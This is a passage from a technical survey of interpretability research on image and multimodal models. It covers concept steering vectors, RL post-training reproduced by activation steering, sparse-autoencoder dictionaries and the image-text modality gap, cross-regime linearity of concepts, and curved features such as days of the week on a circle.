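One experiment combined vectors for two attributes of a face to test whether their effects add. Classifiers found both attributes in 89.7% of pictures, averaged over eight combinations, compared with 78.8% for the gradient-based method. The combination of male and blond had the lowest rate, at 68.4%. In the data, 97% of blond people were women, so the "blond" vector probably included part of the "female" direction.

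The method also worked on SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. Wang, Belkin and Wang added vectors in two or three middle blocks, chosen separately for each of four classes, and generated 256 pictures per class.

| Pictures recognised as the target | Noise alignment only | With learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| Kuvasz | 2.7% | 28.5% |
| Hamster | 1.6% | 81.6% |
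| Tandem bicycle | 0.4% | 82.4% |
| Average | 12.9% | 61.3% |

The 12.9% baseline already includes the high-noise correction, so it is not the accuracy of the unsteered model. Nearly all the improvement came from three classes, for which noise alignment alone had almost no effect. The average FID fell from 220.9 to 151.8, which is still poor. Because the settings differed between classes, the result shows that suitable directions exist in this transformer, but not that one procedure finds them reliably.

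### Fine-tuning as a fixed shift

Many image generators are trained further with reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to raise the score. The scores may reward legible text, the right number of objects, or pictures that people are likely to prefer. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement a fixed set of vectors could reproduce.

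Meral and colleagues left the original model's weights unchanged and added one vector to the output of each block, the same for every prompt, position and random seed. They used separate vectors for the image and text streams, for runs with and without the prompt, and for early and late denoising steps. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this came to 188 vectors containing about 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA trained with reinforcement learning. They adjusted the vectors, without using the reward, to make the steered model's velocity estimates match those of the tuned model as closely as possible.

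The table compares the fitted vectors with simple averages of the change that tuning makes to the activations. It gives the share of the tuned model's improvement that each set reproduced in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Objects as requested | 12.2% | 95.9% |

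On six image models, the fitted vectors reproduced 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain, and on two video models they reproduced 89.8% and 111.9%. The fitted vectors raised the preference score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7. A small LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors did no better on the image models. Training only the vectors with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, produced slightly larger gains in text and preference than full tuning did.

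The vectors also reproduced side effects of the tuning. Tuning for human preference reduced colour variance in the pictures to 55% of its original value and the variety of pictures for a given prompt to 52%. Steering reduced them to 54% and 52%. These changes were not rewarded, so matching them is stronger evidence that the steered model resembles the tuned model than matching the reward alone.

A constant vector can help a frozen model write different words for different prompts because its effect depends on attention, which controls how much each image position draws from the text. Shifting all the text keys by one vector multiplies a position's odds of attending to text rather than image by a factor that depends on that position's query. Suppose 20% of a position's attention goes to text, so the odds are 0.25. A factor of 2 raises the share to 33%, while a factor of one half at another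 position with the same starting share lowers it to 11%.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the text keys and values available to image positions with those from the unsteered model. This preserved only 20.5% of the steering vectors' gain in legible text and 26.4% of the tuned model's gain. Steering and tuning therefore both work mainly by changing what image positions receive from the text.

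The paper's title still goes too far in equating reinforcement learning with steering. For legible text, the fitted vectors reproduced nearly all of the reward but removed only about 69% of the squared difference between the original and tuned models' velocity estimates. They also did less well when fine-tuning taught the model something new. For six fictional people, they recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than a LoRA of equal size. A fixed shift seems better suited to bringing out abilities the model already has than to adding new ones. "More legible text" is also not a concept like "red", since the result depends on many vectors acting together across the network.

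Khayatan and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal language models that give written answers to questions about images. They measured how fine-tuning shifts the activations associated with particular concepts. Adding these shift vectors to the original model's activations approximately recovered the fine-tuned versions of the concepts.

A vector can reproduce nearly all of a change in behaviour without being the one that training produced. For legible text, almost all of the gain from the fitted vectors came from their component orthogonal to the average change in activations. Meral and colleagues also fitted the vectors from two different starting points. The two resulting sets improved text accuracy by nearly the same amount, 0.317 and 0.324, but their cosine similarity was only 0.33.

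## Sparse dictionaries, and whether images and text share directions

A steering experiment starts from a concept that somebody has chosen, such as glasses or Snoopy. Dictionary methods instead rewrite each of the model's vectors as a sparse sum of directions from a large dictionary. These directions may show which concepts the model represents without anyone having to guess them first. Researchers can also use them to check whether an image and its caption share concepts inside the model.

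### A dictionary made of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, took their directions from language. Their dictionary consists of CLIP's text embeddings for 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from web captions. For an image with embedding x, the method finds the weights w₁, w₂, … that minimise

|x − Σ wᵢdᵢ|² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with all wᵢ ≥ 0,

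where dᵢ is the vector for word i. The first term is the error of the sum. The second adds a cost for every unit of weight, which drives most weights to exactly zero. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

Suppose that in two dimensions "red" is (1, 0), "vehicle" is (0, 1), "fire engine" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image is also at (0.6, 0.8). Both 0.6 × red + 0.8 × vehicle and 1 × fire engine reproduce the image exactly, but the first uses a total weight of 1.4 and the second only 1. With λ = 0.2, the best solution is 0.8 × fire engine, with an objective value of 0.36, compared with 0.48 for the best mixture of red and vehicle. A description can therefore leave out a word like "red" only because other words give a lower objective value, even when the image vector has a large component in that word's direction.

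The method described real images with about 5 to 20 words each. For pictures of curly-coated retrievers, it found "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". It also found "swimwear" among the top words for the "woman" class of a standard image collection, and a manual check showed that at least 70 of the class's 600 pictures were of women in swimwear or underwear. Setting the weights for "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero cut accuracy at recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

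The sums classified images nearly as well as the original embeddings, and much better than sums of random directions. But by cosine similarity, they were often no closer to the original embeddings than the random sums were. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embedding that has nothing to do with meaning. Whether or not they are right, the word list leaves out much of the embedding.

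They also tested whether CLIP's embeddings are additive by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. For ImageNet pictures, the best weights for the two separate embeddings were 0.48 and 0.45, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the embedding of the combined image. Image embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which inflates this similarity, as it did in Zaazou and Thomas's test.

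### Learning the dictionary from the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions instead of taking them from a word list. It computes the weights in one step and then forms the sum:

z = max(0, Wx + c) and x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts W, c, b and all the directions dᵢ to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ,

averaged over many vectors. The directions have limited length, since otherwise the network could avoid the cost by shrinking the weights and stretching the directions. A common variant drops the cost term and simply keeps the k largest weights. In the fire-engine example, if each score is the inner product of the image with a direction, the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and k = 1 keeps only "fire engine". The learned directions have no names, so researchers interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

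Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which learns by predicting its input piece by piece. They used 600,000 embeddings of images and captions. For a given number of active directions, SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than an older kind of matrix factorisation. The best variant applied the limit k on active directions to a whole batch, so some inputs could use more directions than others.

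If the directions belong to the model, training another SAE on it should recover them. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on SigLIP 2 from different random starting points, each with 4,096 directions. They matched the directions of each pair of runs as well as possible, and the average cosine similarity between matched directions was only 0.16. Random directions in a space of 768 or more dimensions would score roughly 0.1 on the same test, so most of the dictionary was barely more repeatable than chance.

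Frequently used directions were more stable across runs than rarely used ones. The 512 most active directions carried about 99% of the total weight and had a similarity of 0.92 across runs. They also changed little when the training data ranged from five images per caption to five captions per image. Frequent directions represented concepts like "red" or "two women", while rare ones represented concepts like yaks. A rare direction can therefore be meaningful, but another run may not produce it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) likewise found that directions without a counterpart in a second run were often easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses many interpretable directions.

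### The modality gap

The modality gap between image and text embeddings seems odd in a model trained to match the two, but a simple example shows how it can coexist with correct matching. Let the first coordinate stand for colour, the second for the object and the third for whether the input is an image or a text:

| | Photo | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 2, −2) |
| Blue car | (−1, 2, 2) | (−1, 2, −2) |

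All four vectors have length 3. The photo of the red car has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the photo of the blue car but only 0.11 with its own caption. It still matches its own caption better than the wrong one, where the similarity is −0.11.

CLIP's training loss does not penalize such a gap. The third coordinate adds −4 to the inner product of every photo with every caption. This multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of the loss's fraction by the same factor, which cancels.

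Subtracting one embedding from another in the same modality also cancels the constant part. Red minus blue is (2, 0, 0) for both photos and captions, although no photo lies near its caption. Differences between embeddings can therefore align across modalities even when the embeddings themselves do not. For the same reason, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average word embedding from each word embedding, before looking for weights. Without this step, their results got worse on all three measures.

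Image and caption embeddings differ by more than a constant. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, aligned the average image and caption embeddings and found that images and captions still formed distinct groups. Images contain information that captions lack, such as how a picture was cropped, and caption embeddings partly reflect wording. If such details change along with the concept, the difference between two caption embeddings will not match the difference between two photo embeddings.

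### Do images and captions use the same directions?

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether the learned directions belong to one modality by calculating the share of each direction's activation that came from images. A share of 0.5 means images and text activate the direction equally. In all four models, most directions were near 0 or 1, and weighting them by how much they were used made the split sharper. Almost all of the reconstruction relied on directions that responded to only one modality.

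Many of these directions were nonetheless poor at telling images from captions when used as linear classifiers. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the cutoff that makes the sum sparse. Suppose a "dog" direction scores 0.42 on a photo of a dog and 0.38 on its caption, and the weakest direction that survives the cutoff scores 0.40. The "dog" direction is then active for the photo and zero for the caption, even though its two scores differ only slightly.

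Two single-modality directions can still connect an image with its caption if they point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score. For direction i in the image and direction j in the caption, it is

Bᵢⱼ = average of (zᵢ × z′ⱼ) over matching pairs × cosine of the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ.

For example, if the two weights are 0.8 and 0.5 on a tenth of the pairs and zero on the rest, their average product is 0.04, and a cosine of 0.6 gives a score of 0.024. When the directions have length 1 and there is no constant term b, the scores for all i and j add up to exactly the average inner product between reconstructed images and their captions, so the bridge scores divide up the similarity of matching pairs. The highest scores often linked one visual direction, such as surfboards, to a cluster of related text directions. But the score is calculated only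 from matching pairs, so two directions that are active for nearly everything can score highly without helping the model tell one caption from another.

Dhimoïla and colleagues challenge the conclusion that images and text mostly use separate directions. They argue that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both modalities, and that nothing in an ordinary SAE's training favors such concepts. They added a small term to the loss that rewards similar weights for an image and its caption. The resulting "aligned" SAEs reconstructed the embeddings almost as well as ordinary ones. The share of variance explained went from 0.884 to 0.885 for SigLIP 2 and from 0.859 to 0.837 for the smaller CLIP.

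The table shows the similarity between matching images and captions that came from shared directions, divided by the similarity that came from single-modality directions.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 0.33 | 4.23 |
| CLIP, larger | 1.57 | 4.09 |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 4.07 | 16.02 |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 8.74 | 16.58 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

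According to the abstract, shared directions carry the entire signal that aligns the modalities. This is an overstatement on this measure, since a ratio of 1.48 leaves about 40% to single-modality directions. The claim is better supported for retrieval, where a contribution that is the same for every caption makes no difference. Removing the single-modality directions nearly closed the gap and hardly affected retrieval in five of the six models, but it caused a noticeable loss in the smaller CLIP.

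An SAE rewarded for finding shared directions will find more of them. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked for this with artificial data whose true directions they knew. When the modalities had no identical directions, the extra term rewarding shared directions did not change the result. When they did, the aligned SAE matched the true pattern of use with a score of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary one. This makes shared directions a credible description of real embeddings, but two dictionaries with nearly the same reconstruction error can lead to opposite conclusions about whether images and text share concepts, so that error alone is not enough to choose between them.

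Shared directions also improved arithmetic that combines image and text embeddings. For example, adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo is meant to give the embedding of a sapphire photo, but the result usually lies far from any real image embedding. Keeping only the shared directions of the text brought it closer, lowering a score for how unusual the result was from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP 2 and from 0.97 to 0.77 in the smaller CLIP. Some of this gain may come from removing the constant text offset, which subtracting an average caption embedding would also do.

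### Inside a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model passes image vectors and word vectors through the same layers, so the two could come to share directions. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA-Next, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five of its middle layers and asked people to describe what activated a direction in images and, separately, in text. The two descriptions matched for a larger share of directions in deeper layers. The sample was small, with 250 items across all the layers.

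The steering results were less encouraging. Adding the difference between the model's mean activations on images of two ImageNet classes changed its answers as intended. For example, given a photo of hay bales on a farm and a vector for "pizza", the model described a picnic. But vectors for the same classes taken from text worked no better than random vectors when added at the image positions, whether they came from the model's output vocabulary or from its activations on the class names.

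Differences between layers help explain this. Steering the image positions worked best in early layers, and setting them all to zero after layer 12 hardly made the answers less coherent, although a coherent answer can still be wrong about the image. By then the model has apparently copied what it needs to the text positions. Image and text directions therefore become more alike in layers where the image positions no longer have much influence, so a shared direction there doesn't mean that a text vector can change how the model interprets the image.

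### Editing with a dictionary

Adding a concept vector to a generator requires choosing a strength, and the right strength depends on the picture. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, estimate it with a sparse sum. They built vectors for 5,078 visual concepts by averaging the text embeddings of about 30 phrases for each. For a given edit, a vision-language model lists the relevant concepts, and the method writes the source vector as

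v = Σ wᵢdᵢ + r,

where r is whatever the concepts leave over. It then replaces the source concept's direction and keeps its weight:

v′ = v + w(source) × [d(target) − d(source)].

Suppose the source is 0.6 × cat + 0.5 × grass. Replacing cat with dog gives 0.6 × dog + 0.5 × grass. Adding dog − cat at a fixed strength of 1 gives 1 × dog − 0.4 × cat + 0.5 × grass, which has too much dog and a negative amount of cat.

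In the editing system P2P-Zero, estimated strengths cut unwanted background changes by about half relative to a fixed strength, from 142 to 68 on a perceptual scale. The edited region also matched the target slightly better (21.1 compared with 20.8), so the improvement did not come just from making weaker edits. In a newer system, InfEdit, background changes fell only from 57 to 55 with text vectors and to 53 with scores. The text-vector version decomposes the vector of the source caption, so the weight measures how strongly the caption expresses the concept. Only the score version uses the image itself.

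Concept Lancet builds its vectors from chosen phrases. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used directions learned by 150 SAEs, which they trained on two fast diffusion transformers. To find the direction for a request such as "red dress" without naming thousands of directions by hand, they collected the 64 image patches that most activated each direction, embedded the patches with SigLIP 2 and averaged the embeddings. They then chose the direction whose average was most similar to the text embedding of "red dress", or to the difference between the embeddings of "red dress" and "dress". They added this direction to the activations in the region of the dress at every denoising step.

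The difference worked better than the full phrase, which can match a direction for dresses of any colour. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, it raised the gain in SigLIP 2 similarity between the region and the request from 0.0218 to 0.0306 in one generator, but only from 0.0179 to 0.0199 in the other. The best single directions achieved 86% and 78% of the gain from a reference vector, which is the difference between the activations for the original picture and for one generated from the desired prompt.

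These figures are optimistic because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each picture, kept the one with the highest gain, and used SigLIP 2 both to choose the direction and to judge the result. Their main comparison doesn't include a random direction, which would show how much of the gain comes from picking the best of several strengths. The reference vector went through the same selection, so the percentages are more informative than the gains.

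### Does a good dictionary show that a model is linear?

A successful SAE does not show that the model represents concepts as sums, because an SAE can only produce sums, whatever the data. The earlier four-point example has a perfect sparse reconstruction if each combination gets its own direction, even though its shifts from blue to red were far from parallel.

Variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's success, is also easy to score well on. One SAE from Xu and colleagues explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its directions. A few large components can dominate this figure, as they can dominate R² when researchers don't whiten the embeddings first. Rajaram and colleagues directly tested how well LLaVA-Next performs when it runs on reconstructed activations. Its accuracy on question-answering tests fell only slightly when they replaced the activations at image positions,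 but dropped almost to chance when they replaced those at all positions. They suspect that the tests differed too much from the captions used to train the SAEs.

Finding interpretable directions does not prove that the model learned them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead compared trained SAEs with partly or entirely random ones. In one test on a language model, SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values explained 43% of the variance, while fully trained SAEs explained 85%. The scores for detecting a concept with its single best direction were closer, at 0.67 for the random directions and 0.72 for the trained ones. The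 difference was larger on an editing test, where they scored 0.56 and 0.72. For CLIP, the same paper compared pictures that activated rare directions in trained and entirely random SAEs. Some trained directions in two of the four layers were clearly more coherent, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

Being able to name a direction, or detect a concept with it, is therefore weak evidence. Editing separates trained from random directions better, and repeatability across runs also supports the most active ones. Neither test compares a concept's shifts across contexts.

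### Corners instead of endless directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, applied the sparse-sum model to DINOv2 and then proposed an alternative. They trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on the vectors for image patches, using eight directions per patch. The dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance, but several findings did not fit the idea of many nearly orthogonal directions that are seldom active. Three directions, which encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, were active throughout the data. Some pairs of directions were almost opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Overall, the directions were more similar to each other than random ones are. Part of this similarity may come from the training method, which required every direction to be a mixture of real activations.

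Their alternative starts from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1. The possible averages of a fixed set of vectors fill a convex shape with those vectors at its corners, such as a triangle for three. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. The set of all sums that take one point from each shape is called a Minkowski sum, so Fel and colleagues propose that

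x = (average of corners in shape 1) + (average of corners in shape 2) + …,

with only a few of many shapes in use for any one patch. One shape might stand for kinds of animal and another for colours.

Suppose the animal shape has the corners rabbit (1, 0) and fox (3, 0), and the colour shape has brown (0, 1) and white (0, 2). The sums fill a rectangle. A brown rabbit is at (1, 1), and adding fox − rabbit, or (2, 0), turns it into a brown fox at (3, 1). Adding the same vector again gives (5, 1), which is outside the rectangle and represents nothing. The proposal keeps addition, and at the corners it is the same as an additive decomposition. But it limits how far an edit can move along a direction, which could explain why steering too strongly ruins the output.

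Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Points along a straight line between two patch vectors quickly moved away from real data, while paths through neighbouring data points stayed close. But a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The straight-line result is therefore consistent with the proposal only if different patches use different shapes, which the proposal allows, or if the data leave parts of the shapes empty. Paths through real data points also stay close to the data by construction.

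They also found that mixtures of ten corners per image reconstructed its patches better than an SAE did. However, patches from one image are similar to each other, so they are easier to reconstruct with corners chosen for that image than with a dictionary used for all images. The corners did tend to be active in groups, as the proposal predicts.

If the proposal is right, activations from one layer are not enough to recover the concepts, because different sets of shapes can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments. Fel and colleagues suggest also using the attention weights and earlier layers, since these contain the parts before the model adds them.

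## Does one direction hold for all images and all degrees?

Researchers usually estimate a concept direction from one collection of images and from two values of the concept, such as faces with and without a smile. The direction may fail on images that look very different from that collection, or at degrees of the concept between the two values. Two papers from October 2026 each tested one of these possibilities, one in image encoders and the other in an image generator.

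### From two to three in digits, fingers, dots and spheres

Sonthalia and colleagues call a visually distinct family of images a regime. They asked whether changing the number shown from two to three shifts an encoder's embedding in the same direction in four regimes: handwritten digits, raised fingers, scattered dots and rendered spheres.

Within each regime, they paired the twos and threes one to one by embedding distance, as described earlier. Each pair gives a difference Δₖ, and the mean difference in regime S is the concept direction v(S). Direction consistency is the average cosine similarity between differences and a direction:

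DC(S, S′) = average of cos(Δₖ, v(S)) over the pairs k in regime S′.

When S and S′ are the same regime, the direction comes from all the pairs except the one being tested, so no pair is compared with a direction it helped determine. High values within a regime indicate local linearity, and high values between regimes indicate global linearity.

As a baseline, the researchers replaced the matched pairs with random ones. With m regimes, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.05/m². The fragmentation score is the share of cross-regime combinations that do not significantly exceed the baseline. It is 0 if every direction carries over to every other regime and 1 if none does.

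The table covers 46 encoders and ten concepts, seven of them attributes from MIT-States.

| Change | Images per regime and value | Significant within regimes | Significant across regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 30 | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Cooked to raw | 30 | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Two to three | 100 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 30 | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Ripe to unripe | 30 | 100% | 68.5% |
| Bright to dark | 30 | 99.5% | 77.2% |
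| Ancient to modern | 30 | 100% | 81.7% |
| Foggy to sunny | 30 | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Young to old | 74 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog to horse | about 151 | 100% | 99.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues call strong local but weak global linearity "fragmented linearity". They suggest that a direction carries over from one kind of image to another when the visual cue stays the same. For example, wrinkles show age in both faces and hands, and a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers and the digit 3 share no such cue.

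### Which encoders share a direction

The next table shows direction consistency for "two to three" on pictures of spheres, using directions from each of the four regimes. The supervised model learned from labelled categories, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. A dash means the result was not significant.

| Source of the direction | Supervised | DINOv3 | MAE | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
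| Spheres | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Dots | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Fingers | – | 0.08 | – | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Digits | – | – | – | 0.17 | 0.31 |

Over all 12 combinations of different regimes, the supervised model had a fragmentation score of 0.67 and CLIP had a score of 0. For "clean to dirty", the supervised model scored 0.92 and CLIP scored 0.08.

The shape of a written 3 doesn't resemble three objects, so an encoder has to learn the connection from something else. Of these five models, only CLIP and SigLIP linked written digits to the other regimes with a consistency above 0.03. Both learned from captions, which can use the word "three" in every regime. The models also differ in training data and size, so this comparison doesn't prove that captions are the cause.

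A fragmentation score of 0 doesn't mean that the regimes share one direction. Individual pairs scatter around their mean, which lowers the figures both within and across regimes. Dividing a cross-regime figure by the figure for spheres alone roughly corrects for this and estimates the cosine between the two directions. For dots and spheres, the estimate is 0.11 in the supervised model, 0.40 in CLIP and 0.70 in SigLIP. For digits and spheres in SigLIP, it is 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees. Noise in the estimated directions makes the angles look somewhat larger than they are, but "significant across regimes" still means only that the overlap is detectable, and the directions can differ widely.

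### What the matching assumes

The estimated direction is the same for every one-to-one matching of the images. Each image occurs in exactly one pair, so the mean difference is always the mean of the threes minus the mean of the twos. But the matching does affect how consistent the individual differences look.

Suppose the twos are at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and the threes are at (1, 0) and (1, 3). Matching neighbours gives the difference (1, 0) twice, so each difference has a cosine similarity of 1 with their mean. Matching crosswise gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is also (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it.

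Matching neighbours is correct if the second coordinate represents stroke width in the same way for both digits. But if thin strokes put a two at the bottom and a three at the top, the true differences are the crosswise ones. The method then pairs thin twos with thick threes and finds perfect linearity where there is little. Matching by distance therefore favours the hypothesis under test, and the random baseline does not correct for this because its pairs are unmatched. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are only approximate.

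Even with correct pairs, local significance is weak evidence for a single shared direction. In the earlier four-point example, red shifted the car by (1, 2) and the house by (1, −2). In a large collection with equal numbers of cars and houses, each shift would have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the average shift, even though the two shifts are 127 degrees apart. The supervised model also scored 0.45 for handwritten digits. A positive score mainly shows that the twos and threes have different means, which is likely for any encoder that can tell them apart.

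The cross-regime results depend less on the matching. The average inner product between a regime's differences and a direction from outside that regime depends only on the group means, so the matching can change the cosines only by changing the lengths of the differences.

### When a result is not significant

A result may fail to reach significance because the sample is small rather than because the directions differ. For the same average cosine and scatter, the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so it would be about 2.2 times as large for "dog to horse", with 151 images, as for an attribute with 30. The threshold also gets stricter with more regimes, from p < 0.0125 with two, as for age, to p < 0.0005 with ten. The two concepts that carried over best also had tests that were easier to pass than those for the MIT-States attributes.

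Overall, 52.2% of cross-regime tests were significant, compared with 99.1% within regimes. About 91% of the 13,984 cross-regime tests come from the MIT-States attributes, which had the fewest images, so the true share of regime pairs with some overlap is probably higher than 52.2%. But sample size cannot explain why 85.5% of cross-regime tests were significant for "foggy to sunny" and only 18.3% for "dry to wet", since both had 30 images, although the number of regimes varied between attributes.

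Encoders with stronger local linearity also had stronger global linearity. Sonthalia and colleagues ranked the 46 encoders on each measure and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. For "two to three", τ was 0.68, so the rankings put about 84% of encoder pairs in the same order. Across the ten concepts, τ ranged from 0.38 to 0.89. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because less scatter among the image pairs raises both. But less scatter alone would not change the corrected cosine between dots and spheres, which rose from 0.11 in the supervised model to 0.70 in SigLIP. Directions in the caption-trained models are therefore more alike as well as less noisy.

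The researchers also used a direction from one regime to classify images in another, after estimating the midpoint between the two groups from five images of each. Encoders with higher global linearity were more accurate. Such a classifier can work even when the two directions are 60 degrees apart, if the groups are well separated. At that angle, however, adding the vector to an embedding would miss the target by a wide margin.

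A concept can have different directions in different regimes and still lie in a single subspace. Four directions for four regimes span at most four dimensions, and Trager and colleagues' theorem on partial independence allows this pattern. But knowing those four directions doesn't determine the direction for a fifth regime.

### When the middle stage is off the line

Many concepts come in degrees, but moving further along one vector may not give more of the concept. Suppose that straight hair is at (0, 0), wavy hair at (1, 1) and curly hair at (2, 0). The vector from straight to curly is (2, 0). Moving half of it from straight hair leads to (1, 0), which is one unit from wavy hair, and no other multiple gets closer. The step from straight to wavy, (1, 1), is at right angles to the step from wavy to curly, (1, −1).

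No single direction connects all three stages, but they all lie in one plane, so subspace linearity still holds. Additivity can also hold. If the embeddings of two people follow the same bent path from different starting points as their hair gets curlier, each embedding is exactly a vector for the person plus a vector for the degree of curl. Curvature doesn't rule out directional linearity either, because directional linearity, as defined earlier, concerns one pair of values at a time. Curvature rules out only the assumption that all the degrees lie along one line.

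A subspace is easy to find when there are few stages, because five stages, for example, span at most four dimensions in any model. Finding one is informative if the same few dimensions also fit other people and scenes, or if they fit many more stages than there are dimensions.

### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known curved representations come from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

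When concepts lie on a circle, the same change of meaning needs a different vector at each point. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced, the vector from Thursday to Friday is the Monday-to-Tuesday vector rotated by three sevenths of a circle, or 154 degrees. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.90, so adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday moves it almost directly away from Friday. A rotation by one seventh of a circle would move every day to the next. A linear classifier can still recognise each day, because a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the others.

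To rule out an accidental combination of simpler features, Engels and colleagues tested whether each two-dimensional pattern could be split into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. The circles were among the hardest to split, ranking 9th, 15th and 28th of 1,000 groups from GPT-2.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have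 them without being able to use them for this task.

Points between the days also had meaning. When the text mentioned "very early" or "very late" on a given day, Mistral's activation moved towards the previous or next day. This supports treating the circle as one continuous feature instead of seven separate directions that happen to lie in a ring. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features with several dimensions, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

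### A curved path and a non-linear representation

Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes the idea that features are one-dimensional from the idea that they behave linearly. Researchers had often combined the two. Features behave linearly if the vectors of different features add and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circle can meet both conditions. If "Tuesday" is a point on it, a longer vector in the same direction represents a stronger presence of Tuesday, and the vector for an unrelated feature can still be added. Olah considers linear behavior much more important than one-dimensionality, because giving it up would reopen basic questions about how to interpret a network's weights.

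Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) describe an exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks stored the item at each position at its own order of magnitude. Similarly, the digits of 3.52 share one axis, and only their scale (ones, tenths, hundredths) shows their order. No direction or subspace belongs to the second digit alone, so reading it requires first removing the 3. The smallest networks learned only this solution, while larger ones had linear representations.

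The curved paths found in image models are of the milder kind, since the evidence places them in subspaces of a few dimensions.

### Calendar years and colours

*A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) embedded captions such as "Was built in the year 1900" for every year from 1700 to 2024. In CLIP, the 325 embeddings followed a curve in chronological order. The first principal component alone kept them nearly in order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so a straight direction can be useful for reading a concept even when its embeddings follow a curve.

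To date a picture of a car or a ship, Tekaya and colleagues found the nearest point on a curve fitted to the captions. About 13 dimensions were enough. The average error for one CLIP model was 8.8 years with the curve and 9.5 years when they compared the picture with every caption separately. For a related model, EVA-CLIP, the errors were 7.8 years with the curve and 7.7 without it. The curve is therefore an accurate summary of the captions, and 325 years in 13 dimensions is a much stronger result than five stages in four dimensions. The study did not test a straight line on the same task, so it doesn't show how much the curvature matters for dating.

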